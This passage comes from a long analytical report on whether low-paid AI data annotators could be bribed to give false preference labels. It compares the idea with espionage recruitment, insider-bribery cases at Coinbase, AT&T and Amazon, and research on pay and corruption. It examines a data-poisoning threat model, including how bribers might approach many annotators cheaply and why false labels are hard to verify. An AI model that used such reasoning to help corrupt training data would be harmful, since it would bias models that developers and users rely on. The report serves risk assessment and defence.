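Russia has used messaging apps in a similar way to hire saboteurs in Europe. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held goods for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had been in contact over Telegram with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, and recruited others to carry out the attack. In 2025 a British court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. In May 2024 a Ukrainian teenager started a fire at an IKEA shop in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said he had been promised €10,000 and a used BMW, and that Russian military intelligence was behind the attack. He was sentenced to three years and four months.

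The promised reward was larger for arson than for filming a street, unsurprisingly, since arson is more dangerous. The London case also shows that a chain of middlemen can form within days. The people at the end of such a chain deal only with whoever hired them and may know very little about who wants the work done.

Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter employees was closer to the classic cycle. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. In December 2014 a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch in London. Abouammo later looked up private information about a critic of the Saudi government, and he received at least $200,000 through a Lebanese bank account in a relative's name. An American jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. US prosecutors also charged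 Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who they say viewed the data of more than 6,000 accounts. He left for Saudi Arabia in 2015 and has not stood trial.

Abouammo earned hundreds of times as much as a typical Iranian recruit for work that involved little physical risk and no setting of fires. He had access to Twitter users' private details, which very few people could look up, whereas almost anyone in Israel could film a street.

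### How far the comparison reaches annotators

Like the Israelis recruited by Iran, annotators answer online advertisements, deal with people they never meet and do small tasks whose purpose they may not understand. *Israelis who spy for Iran* (Saltzman, 2026), an opinion article, likens the Iranian assignments to the gig economy, in which simple tasks for small sums seem harmless. Annotation is almost literally gig work, and vendors already hide their clients' names, so an outsider who concealed who was paying would not seem unusual.

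In a false-flag recruitment, the spy lies about who the employer is. One American case shows how well this can suit freelance work. Herbig recounts that James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, was trying to start a consulting business in the 1990s when his neighbour Tai Shen Kuo offered to buy opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong who supposedly worked in academia. The friend was Kuo's contact in the Chinese government. Fondren never found another client. He wrote 30 papers between 1997 and 2008 for $800 to $1,500 each, or at most $45,000 in total. In 2001 he returned to a government job with a top-secret clearance, and some of the later papers contained classified material. Kuo told both Fondren and Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon analyst, that their information was going to Taiwan. Bergersen believed it, but Herbig doubts that Fondren did. Fondren got three years in prison and Bergersen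 got four years and nine months.

Bergersen knew that he was breaking the law and said on a hidden recording that he could go to jail. The false story only made the offence seem less serious, by naming a friendlier recipient. A false employer can likewise hide who is paying an annotator, but the annotator would probably still notice that the labels conflict with the real vendor's instructions, since they have to be entered in the vendor's system. The man who photographed the cigarettes had no other boss telling him to do the opposite. An outsider would have to pass as the vendor or the client to make an annotator believe that the client wants the false labels.

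Small first tasks are less useful for bribing annotators than for recruiting spies. They let a handler find out who follows instructions, and a photograph can prove that the recruit did the job, but a briber can't check a label as easily. Trial tasks would also raise the price. If a week of false labels costs $9, as in the earlier example, two trial tasks at $5 each would more than double the total. A briber paying such small sums would do better to skip the slow steps and approach many people at once, as Iran does, and accept a higher risk of exposure.

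Annotators mostly lack the kind of access that made Ames or Abouammo expensive. Ames could name other agents because he had risen through the CIA over years of promotion and vetting, and few people could have replaced him. An annotator can join a project within weeks and is usually easy to replace, so bribing one should cost much less than governments have paid for secrets.

A closer match in Herbig's data is Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed classified testimony for Congress and federal agencies. He had held this low-paid job for two months and had no security clearance. His employer had lied to government inspectors about its procedures, and Jeffries took home papers he was supposed to destroy. He gave the Soviets more than 40 pages as samples, received nothing, and then asked undercover FBI agents for $5,000. In 1986 a court sentenced him to between three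 and nine years. The weak point was a contractor with careless security, several steps removed from the people whose secrets it handled. The government would have had the same trouble checking security at that firm as an AI developer has at a vendor.

Jeffries volunteered, as most American spies have done, and he knew where to find a buyer because the Soviet Union had offices in Washington. An annotator who wanted to sell false labels would have no such obvious place to go. Volunteers should therefore be rarer in annotation than in espionage, and bribers should have to do more of the searching.

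### Debt, grievance and loyalty compared with low pay

Falk and Brown's hypothesis depends heavily on annotators' low pay. The PERSEREC studies do not test low pay directly, but they record debt. In the 2017 edition, 68 of the 209 spies, or 33%, reportedly had trouble with debt in the months before they began spying, and an immediate financial crisis seems to have prompted 16 people to spy. Brian Regan, an Air Force intelligence analyst who was not poor by annotators' standards, owed more than $50,000 on credit cards and offered satellite secrets to Iraq and Libya for $13 million.

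Whether debt predicts spying depends on how common debt is among people who don't spy. If 10% of comparable employees had similar debts, a figure of 33% among spies would mean that those in debt were more than four times as likely to spy as the rest, but if 33% of comparable employees had them, debt would not predict spying. Herbig has no such comparison group, and warns in the 2008 edition that millions of people with security clearances go through the same troubles without betraying anyone. A prosecutor made the same point about Nicholson, who blamed the cost of his divorce: "an awful lot of people get divorced and don't spy for the Russians".

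There is some indirect evidence about low pay. Many spies of the 1980s were young, low-ranking members of the armed forces, and money was the main motive for 63% of that decade's spies, the highest share of any period. But these service members were also younger and less experienced than other spies, so low pay may not be the explanation. In the Iranian cases, Haaretz found that nearly all the suspects came from low-income or marginalised backgrounds. But handlers were advertising quick cash for odd jobs, and poorer people are more likely to answer such an advertisement. These cases show that small sums attract some people who need money, but not that a poor person is more likely than a richer one to accept the same offer.

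Grievance is harder to separate from pay than the codebook suggests. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent in New York, took about $200,000 from the Soviets. His salary there left him with a two-hour commute each way, loans from his parents and credit card debt, but he later recalled his anger at the FBI, saying "I wanted to hurt them". His pay was low compared with what he thought he deserved and with the cost of living where he had to work. An annotator on a good hourly rate could feel the same way after a pay cut or a tighter time limit. Herbig also cites a 2006 study by Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University that compared espionage with computer sabotage. In most cases of both, stressful events, including punishment by the employer, had made the act more likely. Malicious labelling is more like sabotage than spying, and sabotage needs no foreign buyer. The contractor who told Cox about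 deliberately picking the worst answers apparently acted out of this sort of resentment.

Divided loyalty was almost as common a main motive as money among recent American spies, and many of those who acted on it refused payment. It is not known how many annotators would label falsely out of conviction, but most have no loyalty to the company that uses their labels. The prospect of betraying their country presumably stops many Americans who would otherwise sell secrets for money. An annotator in Nairobi or Manila who mislabels data for a company in California betrays only a client, whose name the vendor may never have disclosed. Such a worker could feel much less moral reluctance than a spy would, whatever the job pays.

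## Bribed support agents and other outsourced staff

Outsourced customer-support agents resemble annotators more than spies do. Like annotators, they work for a vendor where wages are low, serve a technology company abroad, and have little reason to feel loyal to that company. Criminals have bribed such agents more than once. The case most similar to bribing annotators involves Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States.

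### Coinbase and TaskUs

TaskUs, an outsourcing firm based in Texas, had supplied Coinbase with support staff since 2017, including a team in the Indian city of Indore. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) cites an unnamed source who said that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month. To answer customers' questions, the agents could open records with names, addresses, account balances and partial bank details.

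Most of the detail about the bribes comes from a civil complaint that Coinbase customers filed against TaskUs in New York. TaskUs says the allegations are "entirely without merit". The customers' lawyers made the allegations, although Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* attributes them to prosecutors.

The lawyers allege that an agent in Indore agreed in September 2024 to sell customer data to hackers, and photographed her screen with her phone. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports that, according to the complaint, she was paid $200 a picture and took as many as 200 pictures on some days. She and an accomplice allegedly recruited colleagues, and team leaders and operations managers allegedly took part. *8 Shocking Claims from Coinbase Data Breach Lawsuit* (Sephton) adds that TaskUs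 banned phones at desks but, the lawyers say, barely enforced its rules and failed to install software that would have logged which records each agent opened. On 1 January 2025 TaskUs found the agent at her desk with a phone that held data on more than 10,000 customers.

That month TaskUs dismissed 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore, a number it has confirmed. To explain the dismissals, the complaint cites a former employee who said the scheme had spread too far for TaskUs to identify everyone involved. But TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole data, and that the criminals who recruited them also targeted Coinbase's other suppliers. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* to customers likewise blamed "a small number of individuals".

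The stolen records let criminals pose convincingly as Coinbase staff and talk customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. A man who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that his group bribed the agents and gathered the data, other groups ran the scams, and they all split the proceeds. The hackers also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), published that May, and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions.

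The breach affected 69,461 people, according to an official filing cited in CryptoSlate's *Coinbase claims arrest in the $355 million insider extortion scheme*. Coinbase first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. Its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), says the company paid $311.2 million in 2025 to reimburse customers and cover direct legal costs.

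On 26 December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced the arrest of a former support agent in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). Police in Hyderabad made the arrest, which Coinbase reportedly linked to the bribery (The Week, 2025). News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no conviction of a bribed agent. New York prosecutors have charged other people with defrauding Coinbase customers, most recently a Bronx man accused of taking more than $6 million. *Bronx Man Arrested in $6 Million Fake Coinbase Support Scam* (Waqas, 2026) reports no connection between him and the agents. TaskUs has asked the court to dismiss the customers' lawsuit and filed its last brief in January 2026, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. No ruling has been reported since.

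### What the bribes were worth to the agents

For an agent earning $500 to $700 a month, $200 is six to nine working days' pay. But the complaint's figures are hard to reconcile. If the hackers paid $200 for each of the 10,000 customers whose data was on the agent's phone, she alone would have earned $2 million, but the lawyers estimate that all the TaskUs employees together took "half-a-million dollars or more". One picture may have shown several customers, or the hackers may have paid for only some of the pictures. The average price of a record could therefore have been far below $200. If every record came from TaskUs, $500,000 spread over all 69,461 customers is about $7 each.

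If the rate of $200 per picture is right, it is much more than an agent would need to make up for losing the job. An agent on $600 a month who was caught and spent six months out of work would lose $3,600, which 18 pictures would cover. Guilt and fear of prison would raise the lowest bribe an agent would accept, but the hackers could afford to pay well above it. Coinbase's payments in 2025 come to about $4,500 per affected customer, and presumably much of that replaced money the scammers had taken. A buyer who expects to make thousands of dollars from a record has little reason to haggle over $200. The case shows what a buyer can afford to pay for valuable data, but an annotator might accept far less.

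The number of agents who took part also matters for the risk that somebody reports a bribe. At the 2% reporting rate in the earlier example, somebody would probably report a scheme that approached 100 people. According to Sephton, the lawyers say that "dozens, if not hundreds" of employees were involved over about four months. If so, reports must have been very rare, or the managers who received them were part of the scheme. If TaskUs is right that there were only two thieves, the case provides almost no evidence of how often people report offers.

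The mass dismissal also complicates the idea that fear of dismissal keeps workers honest. By TaskUs's own count, more than 220 of the dismissed workers had stolen nothing. An agent who suspects that colleagues are taking bribes may conclude that the whole team will soon lose their jobs anyway. This lowers σ, the job-security term in the formula for the lowest acceptable bribe, so the agent has less to lose by joining in. The agent also has a stronger reason to report the colleagues early, but only if reporting them is likely to save the agent's own job.

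TaskUs caught the agent in Indore because she had a forbidden phone at her desk in a supervised office. An annotation vendor would struggle to catch a bribed annotator this way, because many annotators work at home, where nobody can see a second phone, and a bribed annotator doesn't need to copy anything.

### Payments, phones and online shops

In July 2025 police in São Paulo arrested an employee of C&M Software, a company that connects smaller Brazilian banks to the central bank's payment systems. He told them he had sold his login to hackers for 5,000 reais and received another 10,000 for entering commands for them, about $2,800 in all. In the early hours of 30 June, the hackers had used C&M's access to take about 541 million reais (roughly $100 million) from a single client, around 36,000 times what the employee said he received.

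The American phone company AT&T locked the phones it sold at a discount so that they worked only on its own network. From 2012, Muhammad Fahd, who lived in Pakistan, bribed staff at an AT&T call centre near Seattle to unlock them. He contacted the first employee over Facebook under a false name and had that person recruit others. After AT&T introduced a new unlocking system, he paid staff to install malicious software that let him unlock phones from abroad. US prosecutors said he paid more than $1 million in bribes, including $428,500 to one employee over five years. The scheme unlocked about 1.9 million phones and cost AT&T just over $201 million. In 2021 a judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison.

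Other criminals bribe phone company staff to carry out SIM swaps, which move a customer's number to a SIM card that the criminal holds. The criminal then receives the customer's security codes and can use them to break into bank or cryptocurrency accounts. A shop manager in New Jersey pleaded guilty in 2024 to making swaps for $1,000 each in bitcoin and a share of the profits. In the same year, T-Mobile and Verizon employees received text messages offering $300 a swap. Many quickly posted screenshots online, but the senders were anonymous and, like Iran's handlers, had little to lose from exposure.

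A case at Amazon is closer to false labelling because staff were bribed to change decisions. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six people with paying more than $100,000 to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors, some of them in India. In return, the staff restored products and sellers that Amazon had suspended, passed on confidential information and helped with attacks on competitors' listings. Prosecutors valued the advantage to the sellers at about $100 million. Several defendants later pleaded guilty.

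| Case | Bribes | Reported loss or gain | Ratio | Basis for the bribe figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, 2024–25 | $500,000 or more | $311 million paid out in 2025 | up to 620 | Civil complaint |
| C&M Software, 2025 | about $2,800 | about $100 million at one client | 36,000 | Employee's statement to police |
| AT&T, 2012–17 | more than $1 million | $201 million loss | up to 200 | Criminal case, guilty plea |
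| Amazon, from 2017 | more than $100,000 | about $100 million advantage to sellers | up to 1,000 | Indictment, several guilty pleas |

The ratios are rough, and these cases became well known partly because the sums were so large. A bribed agent whose buyer made $500 would not appear in the table. But in all four cases the bribes were a tiny part of the total, so much larger bribes would hardly have changed the scheme's profits. Someone who stood to gain $100 million from a biased model would not be deterred by the price of bribing a few annotators either, and would worry more about whether the malicious labels would work.

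### Adverts for insiders

Criminals also advertise for corrupt employees. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a study by Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums. Of the study's 85 records, 45 were attempts to recruit insiders. In another 15, someone claimed to have an insider or be able to use one, and 12 advertised services that relied on an employee's access. The rest included stolen data for sale, a guide to recruitment and a complaint.

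Some recruiters posted public adverts or approached particular employees, and others paid brokers and referrers to find people. The recruiters offered a fee for each action, a single payment for access or data, a share of the proceeds or a continuing arrangement. Some looked for people willing to apply for a job at the target company and abuse the position once hired. A separate study by the security company TrendAI, covered in ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore*, also found brokers and referral bonuses.

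Both studies also found deals that used escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the insider has done the job. Intel 471 found staged payments too, so that neither side has to trust the other with the full amount. Brokers make it easier to find a willing employee, and escrow reassures employees who fear not being paid.

Intel 471's 45 recruitment records cannot show how many employees take bribes, because they record offers, not how many people replied, did the work or were paid. Some of the posts are presumably attempts to cheat other criminals. As with the espionage cases, there is no count of the people who ignored an offer.

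The sample also includes only posts that Intel 471 could see. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*, much of this recruitment moves to private channels, so the visible posts probably understate it. That article gives a separate Intel 471 count of 41 insider-related posts in 2025. The increase from 41 to 85 is evidence of growth only if Intel 471 searched the same places in the same way both times.

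Transport companies appeared in 19 of the leads, technology companies in 17 and telecoms companies in 15, but Pogorelec warns that these numbers don't measure how common corrupt insiders are in each industry. Hackread's *Insiders Offered Cash by Cybercriminals to Bypass Company Security* reports advertised payments of up to $15,000 for employees of banks, telecoms and technology firms, but recruiters have an obvious reason to exaggerate what they pay.

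The adverts are more useful as evidence of what criminals want to buy. According to Pogorelec, the criminals wanted employees to look up restricted information, alter accounts, carry out SIM swaps, interfere with shipments, and help with fraud, break-ins or extortion. None of these tasks resembles falsifying training data.

### Why a false label is harder to sell

A buyer can check stolen data before paying for most of it. Nisos, a security company, describes insiders who leak small samples to prove they have access. A fraudster who receives a photographed Coinbase record can call the customer that day to check the details. The Amazon case suggests that a corrupt decision can sell as well as data if the buyer can see the result. A seller who pays to have a product restored can look for it on the website. Someone who pays for a false preference label cannot see whether it was given, and escrow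 does not help because the third party cannot see the label either.

A briber can also benefit sooner from customer data than from a false label. The complaint against TaskUs describes a customer who received a scam call in October 2024, about a month after the agent allegedly began selling records. A false label has no effect until the developer has trained a model on it and released the model, which could take months. In the meantime, the developer might discard the batch or change its training method.

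A stolen record is valuable by itself, but a single false label usually changes almost nothing. A hacker who has bribed a support agent can make money from the agent's first picture of a record and use that money to pay for the next one. Someone who bribes annotators may have to pay many people for many labels before getting any result, and if the scheme stops halfway, the money is probably wasted.

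Stolen customer data also has many possible buyers. The hackers who bribed Coinbase's agents did not need to be good at scams, because they could pass the records to people who were. But a model that favours one company's products or repeats one government's propaganda is valuable mainly to that company or government. A criminal who bribed annotators without a buyer lined up would have few possible customers, and could not easily prove to them that the model had changed or that the bribes were the reason.

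A briber who would gain $1 million from a biased model and has a 5% chance of success can expect $50,000 on average, before paying any bribes. In the earlier example, the expected cost of being exposed was about $64,000 for a briber who approached fifty annotators, so this briber would lose money on average. A data thief who made only $500 from each record could earn $100,000 from 200 records, and the agent in Indore allegedly took that many pictures in one day.

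This is a plausible reason why data theft by bribed staff is common while no cases of label bribery are on record. It applies best to criminals who want money quickly. A government that wants to influence what a chatbot tells people about a war can wait a year for the result, does not need to resell anything and may lose little if someone exposes the scheme. A company that wants chatbots to recommend its products could also be patient, although exposure would harm it more.

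Data theft may also be recorded more often than label bribery partly because its victims notice the harm. People who lose their savings complain, and the lawyers suing TaskUs say that Coinbase had received a growing number of complaints about impostors for months before TaskUs found the phone. A person who gets a slightly biased answer from a chatbot probably doesn't realise it and could not trace it to an annotator, so victims would not expose label bribery. Even so, label bribery is probably much rarer than data theft.

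Annotators also have data they could sell. The contractors on Project Lily read real ChatGPT conversations, and a rival developer might pay for the rubrics that experts write. A buyer could check this data as easily as a customer record, so an outsider who bribes annotators may well ask for data before asking for malicious labels. The outsider would also learn which annotators take bribes, and some of them might later agree to sell labels.

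## How pay affects willingness to take a bribe

An annotator's job premium depends on how much the work pays per hour, counting unpaid time, and how much the worker could earn doing something else.

### What annotators earn

Pay varies enormously, even within one company. Dawn reports that Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, offered $30 to $50 an hour in 2025 to experts in subjects such as biology or programming in Spanish. Remotasks, which Scale AI also owns, reportedly paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale AI says its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates.

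The best figures for the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. At the median rate, someone who waits eight unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones earns about $11.76 an hour.

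For *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. The article describes John, a literature student in Brighton, who earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work but nothing for 12 hours of training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour. Other Outlier workers said that, counting all their unpaid time, they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany, all below the minimum wage. These are the workers' own estimates, and people with a complaint are more likely to talk to a reporter. Scale AI's statement about minimum wages could still be true of its advertised rates.

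Recent figures for poorer countries are scarce. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data from her home in Colombia, told AFP in 2025 that she earned between 5 and 25 cents a task. In 2023 Time magazine reported that the Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI's content filter had taken home $1.32 to $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Unpaid time reduces pay in these countries too. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who spent 22.7 hours a week on the platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. The Fairwork Project assessed 16 online work platforms and found that only 4 ensured that workers earned the minimum wage (Allwork.Space, *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy*, 2025).

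### Who would lose most from dismissal

After a few months John stopped taking tasks, although he still had an account. For someone in his position, the threat of dismissal is no reason to turn down a bribe, because the job is no longer worth anything to him.

Fuentes had far more at stake. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) reports that she developed diabetes soon after moving to Colombia and began working full time for Appen, a labelling platform. She earned about as much as she had at a call centre, so judging by wages alone, she had almost nothing to lose. But her illness kept her at home, where she could not do her old job, so without Appen she would have lost most of her earnings, which averaged $70 a week in good times. AlgorithmWatch found that the work also attracts single mothers and people caring for elderly relatives, who can fit it around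 their duties at home. For them too, comparing the pay with the local minimum wage understates what they would lose.

Professionals who have lost other work may have the highest job premiums. Suppose a former screenwriter annotates for 20 hours a week at $40 an hour and could otherwise earn $15 an hour for the same hours, a premium of $500 a week. With a detection probability of 5% and nine more weeks of expected work, as in the earlier example, the threat of dismissal adds $225 to the lowest bribe they would accept. The threat adds nothing for an annotator who earns $15 an hour and could earn the same in a shop.

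The table compares reported pay with workers' likely alternatives. The last two columns are rough judgements, since none of these sources includes workers' own accounts of what else they could earn.

| Worker | Reported pay | Likely alternative | Job premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| American generalist | $15 an hour, before unpaid waiting | Other low-paid work | Little or none |
| European student with a sideline | $4 to $11 an hour after unpaid time | Minimum-wage job | None or negative |
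| Person who has to work from home | About $70 a week in Fuentes's good period | Very little | Most of the pay |
| Professional who has lost other work | $30 to $50 an hour | Lower-paid job | High while the project lasts |
| Professional earning extra money | $30 to $50 an hour | Another contract | Low |

Few annotators can count on nine more weeks of work, though. Outlier's terms don't guarantee any work, and its contractors talk of the "empty queue" when there are no tasks. Some stay up all night to claim tasks before others do, and a student in Germany gets tasks once a week. In April 2021 Scale AI closed Remotasks Plus, a programme that had attracted Venezuelans with minimum hourly wages and bonuses. A lawsuit filed in October 2024 alleges that Scale AI, Outlier and another company dismissed more than 500 workers without the legally required notice. If the screenwriter expects only one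 more week of work, the $225 falls to $25.

Platforms also suspend accounts with little explanation. An Indian contractor told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended their account for an unspecified policy breach and never paid the $20 to $30 they had earned over three days of comparing pairs of AI answers. If honest workers can lose their accounts this way, staying honest is a less reliable way to keep the job.

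Workers can protect themselves by joining several platforms, and by 2025 Fuentes worked for five. This also lowers the financial risk of cheating on any one platform, because someone with five equally good accounts who loses one gives up only a fifth of their income.

An established account can be hard to replace, however. Appen used to sort accounts into four levels, and new accounts had so little work available that they earned almost nothing. Anyone with a high-level account had in effect posted the kind of bond that Becker and Stigler proposed, but by working through a period of low earnings instead of putting up cash. Appen says it has moved away from these levels.

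### Evidence from public officials

Most research on pay and bribery concerns public officials. *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (Van Rijckeghem and Weder, 1997) compared developing countries and found less corruption where civil servants earned more relative to manufacturing workers, but the effect was modest. A later version, *Bureaucratic Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (2002), estimated that each one-point improvement in a corruption index required raising civil service pay by one to two times the manufacturing wage, and that eliminating corruption would require civil service pay of three to seven times the manufacturing wage. Van Rijckeghem and Weder also warned that causation could run the other way, because corrupt governments are often short of money and may pay badly, assuming that officials live on bribes.

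Comparing hospitals in one city avoids some of these problems. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, examined what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies during a crackdown in 1996–97. Overpriced supplies suggest that someone is taking a cut. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose a little but stayed 10% below their original level. Higher wages made no difference to prices in the first phase, when staff could expect the most auditing, but in the last phase, when auditing was moderate, a 10% higher wage was associated with prices at least 2% lower.

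This pattern fits the bribe formula, in which extra pay deters no one if nobody checks the work, and staff behave well whatever they earn if auditors check everything. U4's *Pay for honesty*, a policy brief based on research in Latin American hospitals, concludes that raising wages is unlikely to work where officials generally go unpunished. Deliberately wrong preference labels are so hard to recognise that annotation vendors probably resemble an unaudited hospital more than a moderately audited one.

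The largest set of actual corruption cases comes from Hong Kong. *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) compares 90 government departments between 1974 and 2019, a period with 933 convictions. When a department's average salary rose by 10%, convictions fell by 10% to 18% and the total value of bribes fell by 4% to 5% over the next one to three years. These figures include only corruption that the authorities discovered. The link also did not hold around 1997, when Britain handed Hong Kong back to China and the public doubted that enforcement would stay strict. Enforcement did not change, so officials apparently responded to the risk of punishment they perceived.

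Ghana's experience seems to point the opposite way. In July 2010 the government doubled police pay, partly to stop officers taking bribes from drivers. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang used lorry drivers' records of every payment on more than 2,100 trips between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou in Burkina Faso. They compared the police with Ghanaian customs officers and with officials in Burkina Faso, who did not get the same rise.

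After the pay rise, Ghana's police spent 19% longer pressing for each bribe and took 25% to 28% more at each stop, an increase of about 25 cents. They let 19% of lorries through without payment, up from 10%, but stopped lorries more often, so the number of bribes per trip stayed the same. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang suggest that the rise increased the income officers felt they should have by more than it increased their pay. They also warn that police bribes may already have been growing, in which case the rise merely failed to reduce them.

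The police in Ghana probably had little fear of dismissal, so they risked little by taking bribes even after their salaries rose. The result is also less discouraging for annotation than it looks, because a higher price per bribe would help the developer. An outsider who wants false labels can give up if annotators ask for too much, whereas a lorry driver has to deal with whoever stops the lorry. However, doubling police pay raised the price of a bribe by only about a quarter.

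Higher pay is also a weaker deterrent when the possible gain is large. An article in strategy+business on theft by shop staff reports that higher wages can outweigh the gains from stealing in ordinary shops and restaurants, but not in casinos or jewellery shops, where a single theft could make someone rich. A government or company with a strong interest in how a model behaves could offer an annotator a bribe that large.

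### A bribery game with random pay

Well-paid and badly paid officials may differ in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of pay. *The Influence of Wages on Public Officials' Corruptibility* (van Veldhuizen, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment that assigned pay at random. The 76 participants, mostly students, played in pairs for 25 rounds in Amsterdam. One player could offer money to the other, who played an official. An official who accepted could still choose between a neutral option and one that benefited the briber but took 30 cents from a charity. Some officials earned the same as the briber and others earned more. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

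In the last 15 rounds, when the players knew the game, low-paid officials accepted 91% of the bribes and high-paid officials accepted 38%. Fear of losing money cannot explain so large a gap, because the expected loss from accepting a bribe averaged about three points for low-paid officials and about four for high-paid ones, while the typical offer was around ten. High-paid officials said afterwards that harm to the charity had been their main consideration, whereas low-paid officials ranked it last. Higher pay therefore seems to have reduced bribe-taking mostly by raising the moral cost, M.

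Van Veldhuizen then ran the game with 84 other people and no risk of punishment. Low-paid officials accepted 97% of the bribes and high-paid officials 79%. The earlier 0.3% risk was tiny, so it may have mattered mainly as a sign that taking the money was wrong. If annotators react the same way, even weak checks could make higher pay more effective at preventing bribery.

Officials in the game also sometimes took a bribe and gave the briber nothing in return. In the version with punishment, low-paid officials took the money and then chose the neutral option 32% of the time, and high-paid officials did so 26% of the time. This happened even though the bribers, unlike someone bribing an annotator, could see the official's choice after each round and stop paying.

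The sums were small and the job was invented, and similar experiments have given mixed results. In a 2002 experiment by Abbink, officials' pay relative to that of uninvolved third parties made no difference to their willingness to take bribes. Van Veldhuizen thinks that officials compare themselves with the person offering the bribe, whom they have in mind when they decide. An annotator may not know who is offering the bribe or what that person earns.

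### Unfair pay and resentment

Annotators can compare their pay with other workers' pay. CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* describes an experiment by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Scott Rick, who paid people either 5 or 25 cents for each answer they reported getting right. When participants knew about both rates, those paid 5 cents cheated more often, even though each false claim earned them less. An Outlier contractor earning $15 an hour can see the company advertising up to $50 for experts.

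A pay cut may make people more willing to take bribes than pay that was always low. In May 2010, a few weeks before the national school-leaving exam, Romania's president unexpectedly announced a 25% pay cut for all public employees. *The Impact of an Unexpected Wage Cut on Corruption* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2014) compared public schools with private ones, which the cut did not affect. Scores on the written Romanian exam rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in public schools, and the pass rate rose by 3.3 percentage points more.

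Borcan and colleagues attribute this to staff helping pupils cheat, often for bribes. They did not observe any bribes, but the exam came too soon after the announcement for better teaching to explain the change. The cut had not yet taken effect, so the staff were no poorer than before. They may have been angry, preparing for the loss, or less worried about losing a job that would soon pay less. In counties with little or no corruption, the announcement had no effect, perhaps because bribery was harder to arrange there. Annotators may be more like the staff in those counties, since they have no established way of selling false labels.

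*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) studied a company that lost two large contracts and cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its three factories. At the first, the president spent about 90 minutes explaining the figures, apologising and answering questions. At the second, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes and left. Theft, measured by missing tools and supplies, rose at both factories, but by less where the president had explained the cut, and fell again once normal pay returned. During the cut, 12 of 53 workers resigned at the second factory, compared with 1 of 64 at the first. With only three factories, local differences could explain some of these results.

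MIT Technology Review reported that when Scale AI closed Remotasks Plus, it told workers the programme had been an experiment that was now over. That is much closer to the vice president's approach. But unlike an angry factory worker who steals a useful tool, an angry annotator gains nothing from a false label except revenge. A briber would give that annotator a financial reason to act on the grievance, and perhaps to stay in a job they would otherwise leave.

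### Online workers and strangers' instructions

Remote work may weaken loyalty to an employer, and attempts to compensate can backfire. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) tested two ways of discouraging misconduct: telling workers about the firm's values and threatening to monitor them. The threat substantially reduced workers' belief that the employer trusted them. Hearing about the firm's values made workers feel that they shared those values, but only when they were not threatened with monitoring. Monitoring could therefore raise the detection probability while lowering M.

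The effect of monitoring may depend on how visible employers make it. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) found that when an employer made its monitoring more visible, remote workers in Kenya did better on parts of the job that earned them no extra pay. The experiment measured work quality, not misconduct.

Some online workers will follow a risky instruction for almost no money. In *It's All About the Benjamins* (2011), Nicolas Christin and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to download and run a program without telling them what it did. The program was harmless, but the workers had no way of knowing that. Of those who viewed the task, 22% ran the program when offered one cent and 43% when offered a dollar.

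The experiment is better evidence about deceiving annotators than about bribing them, because running an unknown program mainly endangers the worker's own computer and nobody asked these workers to betray an employer. It also shows how much workers differ, since more than a fifth ran the program for a cent while over half did not run it for a dollar.

### Does the hypothesis treat poor people as dishonest?

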